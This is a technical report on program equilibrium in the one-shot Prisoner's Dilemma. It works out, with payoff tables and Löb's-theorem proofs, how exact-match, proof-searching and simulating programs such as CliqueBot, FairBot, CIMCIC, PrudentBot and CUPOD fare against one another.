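# What happens when different conditional cooperators meet: exact-match, proof-searching and simulating programs in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

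## The game, the three designs and the rules for scoring a meeting

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the program version, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses C or D. This makes stable cooperation possible even between players who meet only once and care only about their own payoff. Researchers have found several kinds of program that achieve it. One kind cooperates if the opponent's code matches its own, another searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, and a third runs the opponent's code and copies the result. Each kind has a version that cooperates with its own copies, but players who write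 their programs independently may well choose different kinds. The outcome then depends on how the two programs respond to each other.

Oesterheld (2022) examined several such meetings in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, and all calculations below use his payoffs. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
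| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview hosted by Daniel Filan, Oesterheld offered a simple way to read these numbers. Each player either takes 1 for themselves or gives 3 to the other. A player's payoff is therefore 1 if that player defects, plus 3 if the opponent cooperates.

In the ordinary one-shot game, defecting always earns the 1, which is the only part of the payoff a player's own move controls. The 3 depends on the opponent, whose move stays the same whatever the player does. So both players defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

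Other papers use different payoffs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), which works out a whole matrix of program pairings with machine-checked proofs, uses 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When one side defects on a cooperator, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Each payoff is one less than the corresponding payoff in the table above, so every comparison between programs comes out the same.

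### Choosing programs instead of moves

In the program game, player 1 submits a program A and player 2 submits a program B. A(B) is the move that A returns when it receives B's source code. Each player's payoff is the one listed in the table for the moves A(B) and B(A). A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs where neither player can gain by changing only their own program.

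The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always returns C and DefectBot always returns D. If players could submit only these two, the program game would be the ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. A pair of DefectBots is still an equilibrium when programs that use their input are available, because DefectBot plays D against every program and the best reply to D is D.

The difference comes from programs that do read their input. In the ordinary game, switching from C to D doesn't affect the opponent's move, but in the program game, switching programs changes the text that the opponent's program reads, which may change the opponent's move. Switching to a defecting program still gains the 1, but it can now lose the 3. Take the program "if the opponent's code is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both players submit it, each gets 3. If one player submits anything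 else, the comparison fails, the opponent's program defects, and the deviating player gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

Several authors arrived at this program separately. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, Howard (1988) in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and Ariel Rubinstein in a 1998 book. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, rediscovered it and supplied the name, starting from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept, though McAfee's paper is earlier. According to Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, in the 1980s Ken Binmore analysed games between machines with access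 to each other's code and rejected cooperation as irrational.

Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, the payoffs achievable in a program equilibrium are exactly the feasible ones that give each player at least what that player can secure against a hostile opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that minimum is 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore one of many stable results, including mutual defection, so reading source code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

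### Four basic programs

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sorts the cooperative designs into identity-based, proof-based and simulation-based strategies. Four programs are enough to represent them, because the simulation-based design has one version that fails against its own copy and another that fixes the failure. All four need a way to refer to their own text. Oesterheld's 2022 note gives each program access to its own source code, but this isn't necessary, because a programmer can always write a program that reproduces its own text (a quine).

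The identity-based program is CliqueBot, which also goes by the name "Cooperate with Copies":

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's code == CliqueBot's code:
        return C
    return D
```

When two copies meet, the comparison succeeds in both runs and both return C.

The proof-based program is FairBot, which some authors call DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation":

```
FairBot(opponent):
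    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    return D
```

PA is Peano Arithmetic, the usual formal theory of whole numbers. It can express facts about programs and proofs because numbers can encode both. Two copies cooperate because Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that the proof each one looks for exists, even though each copy's move seems to depend on the other's. Barasz and colleagues credit this discovery to Vladimir Slepnev. His draft *loebian cooperation version 2* already describes the aim as a program that cooperates with any similar enough implementation of the same algorithm, whatever its coding style or comments.

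The naive simulator, or MirrorBot, does the most obvious thing one can do with somebody else's source code, which is to run it:

```
NaiveSimulator(opponent):
    return opponent(NaiveSimulator)
```

This simulating program does not cooperate with its own copy, because each run starts another and none ever returns a move.

The grounded simulator adds one line:

```
GroundedSimulator(opponent):
    with probability ε: return C
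    return opponent(GroundedSimulator)
```

Here ε is a small positive number. When two copies meet, each run in the chain of simulations has probability ε of returning C without simulating further. The chain therefore ends with probability 1, and every earlier run copies the last run's C. Oesterheld introduced this program in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) and compared it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extend the comparison in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), where each level of simulation corresponds to a round in a repeated game. The program is called "ε-grounded FairBot" in the literature, but it does not search for proofs. In this report, "FairBot" alone always means the proof-searching program.

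### Scoring a meeting

The procedure is the same for any two programs A and B. Run A on B's source code and note its move. Run B on A's source code and note its move. Write the two moves as an ordered pair, with A's first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, express the whole procedure as a single function:

```
outcome(A, B) = (A(B's code), B(A's code))
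```

The warm-up exercise pairs CooperateBot with DefectBot. CooperateBot returns C and DefectBot returns D, so the outcome is (C, D). CooperateBot gets 0 and DefectBot gets 4.

When a simulating program plays, its opponent may run more than once, and only the run on the opponent's own turn counts as its move. For example, when the naive simulator plays CooperateBot, it first runs CooperateBot on the naive simulator's own code. That run returns C, so the naive simulator returns C. CooperateBot then takes its own turn, reads the naive simulator's code and returns C, so the outcome is (C, C). The difference between the two runs matters only if the opponent uses random numbers, because the simulated run may then return C and the real one D.

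One can seldom run proof-searching programs. A search through all proofs up to some length is finite, but as Duclaux and colleagues point out, it takes hopelessly long in practice. One can instead determine such a program's move by proving, from outside the program, whether the proof it searches for exists.

A meeting can end in the following ways.

| Result | Payoffs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | 3, 3 | Naive simulator and CooperateBot |
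| (D, D) | 1, 1 | Two DefectBots |
| (C, D) or (D, C) | 0, 4 or 4, 0 | CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| Probabilistic | Expected values | Grounded simulator and DefectBot |
| No output | Depends on a convention | Two naive simulators |

In the (C, D) and (D, C) cases, one program exploits the other. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent defects while the program cooperates. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with its own copy, which also cooperates. FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true.

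DefectBot always defects. The grounded simulator cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs DefectBot, gets D, and defects. Each player gets 1 for defecting plus 3 if its opponent cooperates, so DefectBot expects 1 + 3ε and the grounded simulator expects 1 − ε. With ε at 0.1, these are 1.3 and 0.9, so the grounded simulator is slightly exploitable, by design. A cooperative player gets 3 against a grounded simulator, so DefectBot does better than a cooperative player once ε passes 2/3, the same bound that appears in Oesterheld's equilibrium results.

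A cell can also stay blank because nobody knows the result. Some pairings that involve length-limited proof searches have a definite result, but it depends on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. Duclaux and colleagues call these open cells.

A matrix lists the programs as both rows and columns. Each cell shows which of these results occurs when the two programs meet, with the row program's move first. Once the payoffs are filled in, the matrix also shows which programs are best replies to which, and so which pairs are equilibria.

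### Conventions that change the results

Four matters look like housekeeping, and yet each of them can turn one result into another.

The matrix counts two programs as identical only if they match character for character, which is also the reading that Levine gives. This is the strictest reading, and it makes CliqueBot extremely sensitive to small differences. Oesterheld's examples in the Filan interview are an extra space, or one player writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, else defect" while the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". Either difference is enough to produce (D, D) between two programs with the same purpose. Barasz and colleagues make the same point about two CliqueBots that encode programs as numbers in different ways. A looser comparison would change some cells of the matrix. In the formal system of Duclaux and colleagues, for instance,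 a program is a structured object with no layout, so a stray space could not break a match, though the reversed "if" still would.

The papers differ in how they handle a program that never returns a move. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using a language without loops, in which every program halts. If a faulty program fails to determine an action, he gives a very bad payoff to whoever submitted it and a very good one to everybody else. Duclaux and colleagues admit only sets of programs in which every member halts against every member, including a copy of itself, which rules out the naive simulator. Oesterheld's 2022 note either assumes that programs halt or treats a failure to halt as a default move, "say, D".

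When two naive simulators meet, neither outputs a move, so their score depends on the scoring rule. With D as the default they score (D, D) and get 1 each, and with C as the default they score (C, C) and get 3 each, which makes the least successful of the four designs look good. Of the other two rules, one leaves the cell out and the other adds a penalty. Defaulting to D also lets a program written to loop forever do exactly as well as DefectBot, earning 4 against CooperateBot. It is sensible to mark such a cell "no output", so that readers don't mistake it for a defection the program computed, and to use the default of D only when payoffs are needed.

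Practical contests need time limits. Filan recalls a tournament for such programs, run with a prediction market, that disqualified any entry whose code ran too long. In Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, payoffs shrink as a program uses more computation time. A program can also contain its own time limit, and its designer then has to decide what it does when the limit expires.

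Suppose that two identical simulators each run the other for at most n steps and play a fixed fallback move if they have no answer by then. Neither simulation finishes in time, because a run that contained a complete run of an identical program would have to take longer than itself. Both programs therefore play the fallback, so they cooperate if it is C and defect if it is D. But an opponent can exploit a fallback of C by idling for n steps and then defecting, which earns it 4.

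FairBot's limit is on the length of proofs. The pseudo-code above has no limit and, strictly speaking, does not describe a program, because no general procedure can establish that a proof does not exist. Barasz and colleagues handle this by treating their agents as formulas of arithmetic, so that "FairBot defects" means that there is no proof. The unlimited version is easier to reason about and comes first. The limited version searches only for proofs up to a length k, its proof budget. It is a program, but its moves can depend on k. If k were ten characters, FairBot would defect even against CooperateBot, because no proof is that short.

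Programs may or may not have access to random numbers. Tennenholtz's programs return a pair of probabilities, one for each move. In Oesterheld's 2022 note, each program receives an endless string of random bits along with the opponent's code. If ε is 1/8, for example, the grounded simulator cooperates without running a simulation when its first three bits are all 0. Each simulated copy has to draw fresh bits, because a copy that reused the outer run's bits would fail the same test, start another simulation, and never stop.

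Duclaux and colleagues require each program to return one definite move against each opponent, which excludes the grounded simulator. Critch and colleagues mention a variant, due to Adam Kalai and co-authors, in which the programs are deterministic but the players may pick their programs at random. The naive simulator could still run forever in this variant. If each player submits CooperateBot with probability ε and the naive simulator otherwise, then with probability (1 − ε)² both submit the naive simulator, and the two programs never halt. The grounded simulator avoids this because it makes a new random choice at every level of simulation, so the matrix has to include programs that can use random numbers while they run.

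## Exact-match programs against every other design

CliqueBot's row of the matrix is the easiest to fill in. It defects against anything except an exact copy of itself, so only the other program's response to a defector is left to work out. Some of the results below come from published papers, while those marked "derived" were worked out from the definitions of the two programs.

CliqueBot defects against both constant programs. CooperateBot cooperates regardless, so the outcome is (D, C) and CliqueBot gets 4. Against DefectBot, the outcome is (D, D) and each program gets 1.

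### Two CliqueBots with different text

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) calls the exact-match program IsMeBot. It adds two cases to those of the stray space and the reversed "if": a version with an extra comment, and a pair of versions written in C++ and Python. Each of these meetings ends in (D, D), so each player gets 1 instead of 3.

Neither programmer necessarily made a mistake, since each program cooperates with its own copies as intended. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a hypothetical example in which the second version comes from someone in a different community, who had no reason to use the same wording. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

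A test for identical behaviour on every input would also tell the two programs, A and B, apart, just as the text comparison does (derived). Given A's text as input, A returns C because the text matches its own, while B returns D. The programs share a design, but each compares its input with a different text.

### Proof-searching programs

CliqueBot defects against FairBot whatever FairBot does, because their texts differ, so this case doesn't need Löb's theorem. FairBot tries to prove that CliqueBot cooperates with it. This is false, and a sound system proves no false statements, so the search fails and FairBot defects. The outcome is (D, D), as Oesterheld states in his 2022 note.

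This result doesn't depend on the proof budget. A false statement has no proof of any length, so FairBot defects whether it searches for proofs of up to ten characters or up to a billion. Duclaux and colleagues use the same argument to show that FairBot defects against DefectBot at every budget, but it cooperates with its own copy only once the budget is large enough.

PrudentBot and CliqueBot also reach (D, D). PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot and, like FairBot, that its opponent cooperates with it. CliqueBot meets the first condition, but there is no proof of the second.

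CIMCIC cooperates if it proves the statement "if CIMCIC cooperates, the opponent cooperates". CIMCIC defects against CliqueBot, which makes this statement true, because in logic an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. The argument for FairBot therefore doesn't carry over, and CIMCIC's proof search must fail for some other reason.

If the search found a proof, CIMCIC would cooperate. Because the proof system is sound, it would also be true that CIMCIC's cooperation implies CliqueBot's, so CliqueBot would cooperate too. But CliqueBot defects, so no proof can exist, CIMCIC defects, and the outcome is (D, D). Critch and colleagues use this reasoning to show that no opponent can exploit CIMCIC, and Duclaux and colleagues have a machine-checked version of it.

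So the statement is true, but PA cannot prove it. PA proves that the two texts differ, and therefore that CliqueBot defects. Given that fact, CIMCIC's statement is equivalent to "CIMCIC defects against CliqueBot". CIMCIC defects exactly when PA does not prove the statement. The statement is therefore equivalent to its own unprovability in PA, like the sentence Kurt Gödel used to show that arithmetic contains truths it cannot prove (derived).

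### Simulating programs

The naive simulator never returns a move against its own copy, but it does return one against CliqueBot. It runs CliqueBot on the simulator's code. CliqueBot compares that code with its own, finds a difference and returns D. CliqueBot runs no simulation itself, so the process ends after one step. The simulator copies the D, and the outcome is (D, D) (derived).

The grounded simulator plays against CliqueBot as it does against DefectBot, cooperating with probability ε and otherwise copying its opponent's defection. The expected payoffs therefore also match that case, with 1 + 3ε for CliqueBot and 1 − ε for the simulator.

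| ε | CliqueBot | Grounded simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

These payoffs are derived, and they differ slightly from the published account. Oesterheld writes that CliqueBot defects against the four other programs in the note and that they defect against it. But one of the four, the grounded simulator, cooperates with CliqueBot with probability ε. The note includes this probability in a neighbouring case, where PrudentBot defects because its threshold is too strict for the grounded simulator to pass. There the simulator plays C with probability ε and D otherwise. The same mixture applies against CliqueBot, because the simulator copies a defection in both cases. The omission doesn't affect the note's main result, which concerns how the other four programs treat each other, but it does mean that CliqueBot earns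 a little more from a grounded simulator than from FairBot.

An author can reduce the loss by choosing a smaller ε, but then two grounded simulators take longer to finish when they meet. The chain contains 1/ε runs on average, or 20 at ε = 0.05 and 100 at ε = 0.01.

CliqueBot does far better against one of the probing simulators, which run the opponent against fixed test programs. Duclaux and colleagues define a program called DBot that runs the opponent against DefectBot and returns the opposite move. When DBot runs CliqueBot against DefectBot, the texts differ, so CliqueBot returns D and DBot cooperates. CliqueBot compares its own text with DBot's, finds a difference and defects. The outcome is (D, C), which gives CliqueBot 4 and DBot 0 (derived). DBot's single test cannot distinguish a program that defects only against defectors from one that defects against nearly everybody, though it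 seems a sensible way to reward opponents that cannot be exploited.

Testing the opponent against CooperateBot as well, or instead, prevents this. TitForTatBot copies the opponent's move against CooperateBot. CliqueBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects against CliqueBot and the outcome is (D, D). OBot and EBot, from the same paper, each combine several tests and cooperate only if the opponent cooperates in at least one. CliqueBot defects in all of them, so these outcomes are also (D, D). All three results are derived.

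### Why the other author cannot repair these cells

Most of these meetings end in mutual defection, although both authors may have wanted cooperation. Raising FairBot's proof budget or replacing PA with a stronger system wouldn't make CliqueBot cooperate, and neither would changing the simulator's ε, because the new program still wouldn't be identical to CliqueBot.

Making the other program more generous only lowers its author's payoff. Suppose FairBot's author adds the line "if the opponent is CliqueBot, cooperate". The outcome changes from (D, D) to (D, C), and the author's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

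A program can also imitate CliqueBot at run time, by running whatever code it receives with that same code as input and returning the result. Given CliqueBot's code, it runs CliqueBot on CliqueBot, gets C and cooperates. But CliqueBot compares the submitted text, which still differs from its own, and defects, so the imitator gets 0 (derived).

The other author can get CliqueBot to cooperate only by submitting CliqueBot's exact text. Critch describes this as the incentive the program creates, since the best way to do well against IsMeBot is to submit IsMeBot. But the players submit their programs without seeing each other's, so the author would have to know the text in advance.

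CliqueBot's author can sometimes achieve mutual cooperation without any change to the other program. Barasz and colleagues discuss adding a list of other programs with which CliqueBot should cooperate. If the list includes the exact text of a particular FairBot, the modified CliqueBot cooperates with that FairBot, which cooperates in return if its proof budget is large enough to prove that CliqueBot will cooperate. Listing a naive or grounded simulator also produces (C, C), because the simulator copies the cooperation (derived).

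Listing another CliqueBot is dangerous, however, because if A's list includes B's text but B accepts only B, A cooperates and B defects. For mutual cooperation, both programs would have to list each other. They cannot do this by quoting each other's text, because each would have to be longer than the other. Their programmers could instead agree on a recipe from which either program can rebuild both texts, as a quine rebuilds its own (derived). But programmers who can agree on a recipe could just as easily agree to submit the same program.

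Barasz and colleagues object more broadly that a list requires the programmer to decide beforehand which programs deserve cooperation, instead of having the program work this out. The modified CliqueBot would defect against a FairBot with a slightly different proof budget, because that FairBot would not be on the list.

### What the rigidity buys

CliqueBot gives up 2 points whenever it meets a differently written cooperative program, but it never gets less than 1, because no opponent can exploit it. FairBot and CIMCIC offer the same protection only if their proof system is sound. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, and FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot. CliqueBot only compares two finite texts, so it needs no such assumption and no proof budget, and it always halts.

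Exact matching also makes mutual cooperation a stricter equilibrium. Critch defines a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which replacing either one would lower that player's payoff, whereas the usual definition requires only that replacing it brings no gain. Two CliqueBots meet Critch's definition because any replacement reduces the player's payoff from 3 to 1 or 0. Two FairBots don't, because a player can replace FairBot with CooperateBot and still get 3. The remaining FairBot can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates too.

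Safety alone would not justify choosing CliqueBot over DefectBot, because DefectBot never gets less than 1 either. Duclaux and colleagues leave CliqueBot out of their matrix of twelve programs, but each of the twelve responds to it in the same way as to DefectBot, provided that proof budgets are large enough (derived). DefectBot's row is therefore a close guide to what CliqueBot's would contain. DefectBot exploits CooperateBot, DBot and two "troll" programs that cooperate with everything except one named opponent. Against the other eight, including itself, it ends in mutual defection.

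The proviso matters for CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that the opponent will defect. Proving that DefectBot defects only requires reading off a constant. Proving that CliqueBot defects also requires showing that two texts differ, so the proof is likely to be longer. There may therefore be budgets at which CupodBot defects against DefectBot but still cooperates with CliqueBot, which would then get 4 instead of 1. With large budgets, CliqueBot and DefectBot earn the same against all twelve programs and differ only when each meets its own copy, where CliqueBot gets 3 and DefectBot gets 1.

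## Proof-searching programs against each other

CliqueBot compares texts, so it defects against cooperative programs whose text differs from its own. A proof-searching program searches for a proof about what its opponent does, so two programs with different texts, or even different designs, can reach (C, C). The programs below search proofs of every length unless a budget k is given. A later section covers the results that change when proof length is limited.

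### Löb's theorem

Write PA ⊢ P for "PA proves P". The symbol □P stands for the sentence of arithmetic that says "PA has a proof of P". Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that connects the two:

**If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.**

In words, if PA can prove that P is true whenever P is provable, then PA can prove P. This seems wrong at first because anyone who trusts PA believes □P → P for every sentence P, including false ones, since a false sentence has no proof. But PA can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can prove anyway.

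Suppose P is the false sentence 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, or in other words that PA is consistent. If PA could prove this, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about PA. If PA proves P, it can check that proof, so it also proves □P. PA can combine proofs, so □(P → Q) and □P together give □Q. PA can also prove that it can check its own proofs, which gives □P → □□P. The proof also needs a sentence Ψ that refers to itself, as a quine does, meaning "if PA has a proof of Ψ, then P". If PA proves □P → P, then it also proves every line below.

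| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P) | Construction of Ψ |
| 2 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P) | A proof of Ψ gives a proof of the right-hand side of line 1 |
| 3 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | PA can check its own proofs |
| 4 | □Ψ → □P | Lines 2 and 3, combining proofs |
| 5 | □Ψ → P | Line 4 and the assumption □P → P |
| 6 | Ψ | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | □Ψ | PA checks the proof that ends at line 6 |
| 8 | P | Lines 5 and 7 |

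### Two FairBots

Call the two programs FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Barasz and colleagues derive the outcome as follows, and PA again proves every line.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | Definition of FairBot₁ |
| 2 | □A → B | Definition of FairBot₂ |
| 3 | (□A and □B) → (A and B) | Lines 1 and 2 |
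| 4 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each half |
| 5 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A and B | Löb's theorem |

PA therefore proves B, so FairBot₁ finds a proof and cooperates. PA also proves A, so FairBot₂ cooperates too, and the outcome is (C, C).

The derivation doesn't assume that the two programs have the same text. If they did, A and B would be the same sentence, and Löb's theorem would apply directly to □A → A. Barasz and colleagues call this coincidence "a tidy logical accident" and give the longer proof to show that cooperation doesn't depend on it. The proof requires only that PA can establish lines 1 and 2 from the two source codes. Any two programs for which PA can do so will cooperate, which makes the mixed pairings below fairly easy to work out.

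### Why the circle does no harm

Over several presentations, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do against each other. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted that the proof search would run out and the program would return D (defect).

FairBot searches for a finite proof and never runs its opponent, so two FairBots avoid the endless recursion that occurs when two naive simulators meet. The proof doesn't have to contain the whole chain that people usually expect, in which each FairBot needs a proof that the other has a proof that the first has a proof, and so on. Line 5 of the derivation shows that mutual cooperation would follow if a proof of it existed, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists.

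The programs' definitions alone are also consistent with mutual defection. If no proof of cooperation exists, both programs defect, and then there is no true statement of cooperation to prove. But the derivation shows that PA does have such a proof, so both cooperate. They do so because a FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof and defects when it doesn't. Reversing this rule also reverses the outcome, as the CUPOD example below shows.

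The derivation is still somewhat unsatisfying, because Ψ has no obvious meaning for the two players. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that there is a more direct proof that refers to itself as a whole. It would run: "This is a proof of cooperation, so cooperation has a proof, so both programs cooperate."

### CIMCIC and PrudentBot

CIMCIC stands for "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation from the opponent":

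```
CIMCIC(opponent):
    if PA proves "if CIMCIC(opponent) = C, then opponent(CIMCIC) = C":
        return C
    return D
```

This statement is weaker than the one FairBot looks for, because adding one line to any proof that the opponent cooperates gives a proof of the conditional.

PrudentBot is a FairBot with a second test:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(PrudentBot) = C"
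       and PA+1 proves "opponent(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    return D
```

This is the strict form. The threshold form replaces the second statement with "opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ". The two forms differ only when the opponent randomizes.

The second test is there because FairBot and CIMCIC both cooperate with CooperateBot and get 3, although defecting would get them 4. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They argue that many things in the world behave like CooperateBot, and that nobody hesitates to "defect" against them. Their example is a cold virus that could mutate to make its host much sicker but doesn't, which does not oblige the host to spread it in return.

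PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot fails the second test. Barasz and colleagues also prove that a program of this kind needs some test involving a third program. Suppose that a program X decides only from what PA can prove about how X and its opponent play against each other. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. But PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, so X cannot distinguish them and cooperates with both.

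### Why PrudentBot needs PA+1

PrudentBot cooperates with a FairBot only if its second search finds a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does defect against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove it.

FairBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so no search in PA would ever fail. Proving that a particular search fails would therefore also prove that PA is consistent. A consistent PA cannot prove this, although it can prove that a search succeeds. A program's move is therefore much easier to prove when it follows from a successful search than when it is the default.

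PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent. FairBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates must therefore fail, and FairBot defects.

PA+1 also proves that CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, which Oesterheld treats as clear. Suppose CIMCIC cooperated. Its search would then have found a proof that its cooperation implies DefectBot's. PA also proves that DefectBot defects, so PA would prove that CIMCIC defects. But PA can check the proof the search found, so it would also prove that CIMCIC cooperates. PA would then be inconsistent, which the axiom of PA+1 rules out.

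PA+1 belongs to a sequence of systems in which PA+(n+1) is PA+n plus the axiom that PA+n is consistent. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that for any two of the programs they define, some system in the sequence can prove what both do. For example, proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot takes PA+2. PrudentBot defects because its search for a proof in PA+1 fails, and proving that failure requires proving that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 cannot do.

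PrudentBot's second search has to use a stronger system than its first. If both searches used PA, PrudentBot would defect against FairBot, CIMCIC and its own copies, because PA cannot prove that any of them defects against DefectBot. If both used PA+1, PrudentBot would still defect against its own copies, because its defection against DefectBot would then depend on a failed search in PA+1, and a proof of that would need PA+2 (derived).

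### The mixed pairings

**FairBot and CIMCIC.** Let F be "FairBot cooperates with CIMCIC" and M be "CIMCIC cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's definition gives □M → F. If PA proves F, it also proves "if M, then F". CIMCIC cooperates when it finds a proof of that statement, so □F → M. These two implications have the same form as lines 1 and 2 for the two FairBots, so the same steps lead to (C, C). Critch and colleagues proved this result for length-limited programs with large enough budgets.

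Two differently written CIMCICs also cooperate, by the same reasoning. This may be surprising, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, with nothing to start them off. When the two texts are identical, the result doesn't need Löb's theorem, because CIMCIC only has to prove "if CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC, then CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC", which has the form "if P, then P" (derived).

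**PrudentBot and FairBot.** Let P be "PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot" and F be "FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot". FairBot's definition gives □P → F. PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves F and PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it can verify PA+1's proof, which is enough to establish the second condition. So PA proves □F → P, and the outcome is (C, C). Barasz and colleagues use the same argument for two PrudentBots.

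**PrudentBot and CIMCIC.** Oesterheld's proof applies Löb's theorem to one program's move instead of to both at once. Let M be "CIMCIC cooperates with PrudentBot" and P be "PrudentBot cooperates with CIMCIC". PA proves each of these lines:

```
1.  □M → P     PrudentBot's definition (PA can check that CIMCIC passes the second test)
2.  □M → □P    from line 1, since PA can check and combine proofs
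3.  □P → M     CIMCIC's definition
4.  □M → M     lines 2 and 3
5.  M          Löb's theorem
```

PA proves M, so PrudentBot's first search succeeds. Its second search succeeds too, so PrudentBot cooperates. By line 1, PA also proves P, and therefore the conditional statement CIMCIC searches for. CIMCIC also cooperates, and the outcome is (C, C).

FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot all cooperate with each other and with their own copies when proof length is unlimited. With a length limit, it is an open question whether PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot, CIMCIC and its own copies.

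### Programs that cooperate by default

CUPOD, or "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", is the program that appeared earlier as CupodBot:

```
CUPOD(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(CUPOD) = D":
        return D
    return C
```

CUPOD looks more generous than FairBot, because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If PA is sound, CUPOD never defects against a program that cooperates with it, yet it defects against its own copy. Let A now be the sentence that the first of two CUPODs defects, and B the sentence that the second does. If PA proves A, the second program defects, and if PA proves B, the first one does. So PA proves □A → B and □B → A. The derivation for two FairBots then proves that both CUPODs defect, and each gets 1.

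CUPOD does even worse against FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that CUPOD cooperates. But CUPOD cooperates only when its search for a proof that its opponent defects fails, and PA cannot prove that a search fails, so FairBot finds no proof and defects. FairBot's defection also results from a failed search, so CUPOD cannot find a proof of it and cooperates. The outcome for FairBot and CUPOD is (D, C), with payoffs of 4 and 0 (derived).

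PrudentBot and CIMCIC exploit CUPOD in the same way as FairBot does (derived). PrudentBot, like FairBot, needs a proof that CUPOD cooperates. CIMCIC needs only a proof that CUPOD cooperates if CIMCIC does, but if it found one, PA would also prove that CIMCIC cooperates, and therefore that CUPOD does. None of the three finds the proof it needs, so all three defect. CUPOD cannot prove that any of them will defect, so it cooperates.

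Critch and colleagues also define DIMCID, which defects if it proves that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They state that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every program once its budget is large enough. Suppose PA proves that DIMCID defects. Then PA can also prove "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", because the first half is false. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, whatever the opponent does. FairBot against DIMCID therefore gives (D, D), another result that the 2022 paper had left open.

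### The argument from swapping C and D

The derivation of (D, C) for FairBot and CUPOD relies on proof searches without a length limit. If each program instead searches only for proofs of at most k characters, the statement "this search finds nothing" concerns finitely many texts, and PA can prove it by checking them all. Gödel's theorem no longer rules out such a proof, but it may not fit within k characters. Critch and colleagues conjectured that the outcome was still (D, C) and listed this as an open problem.

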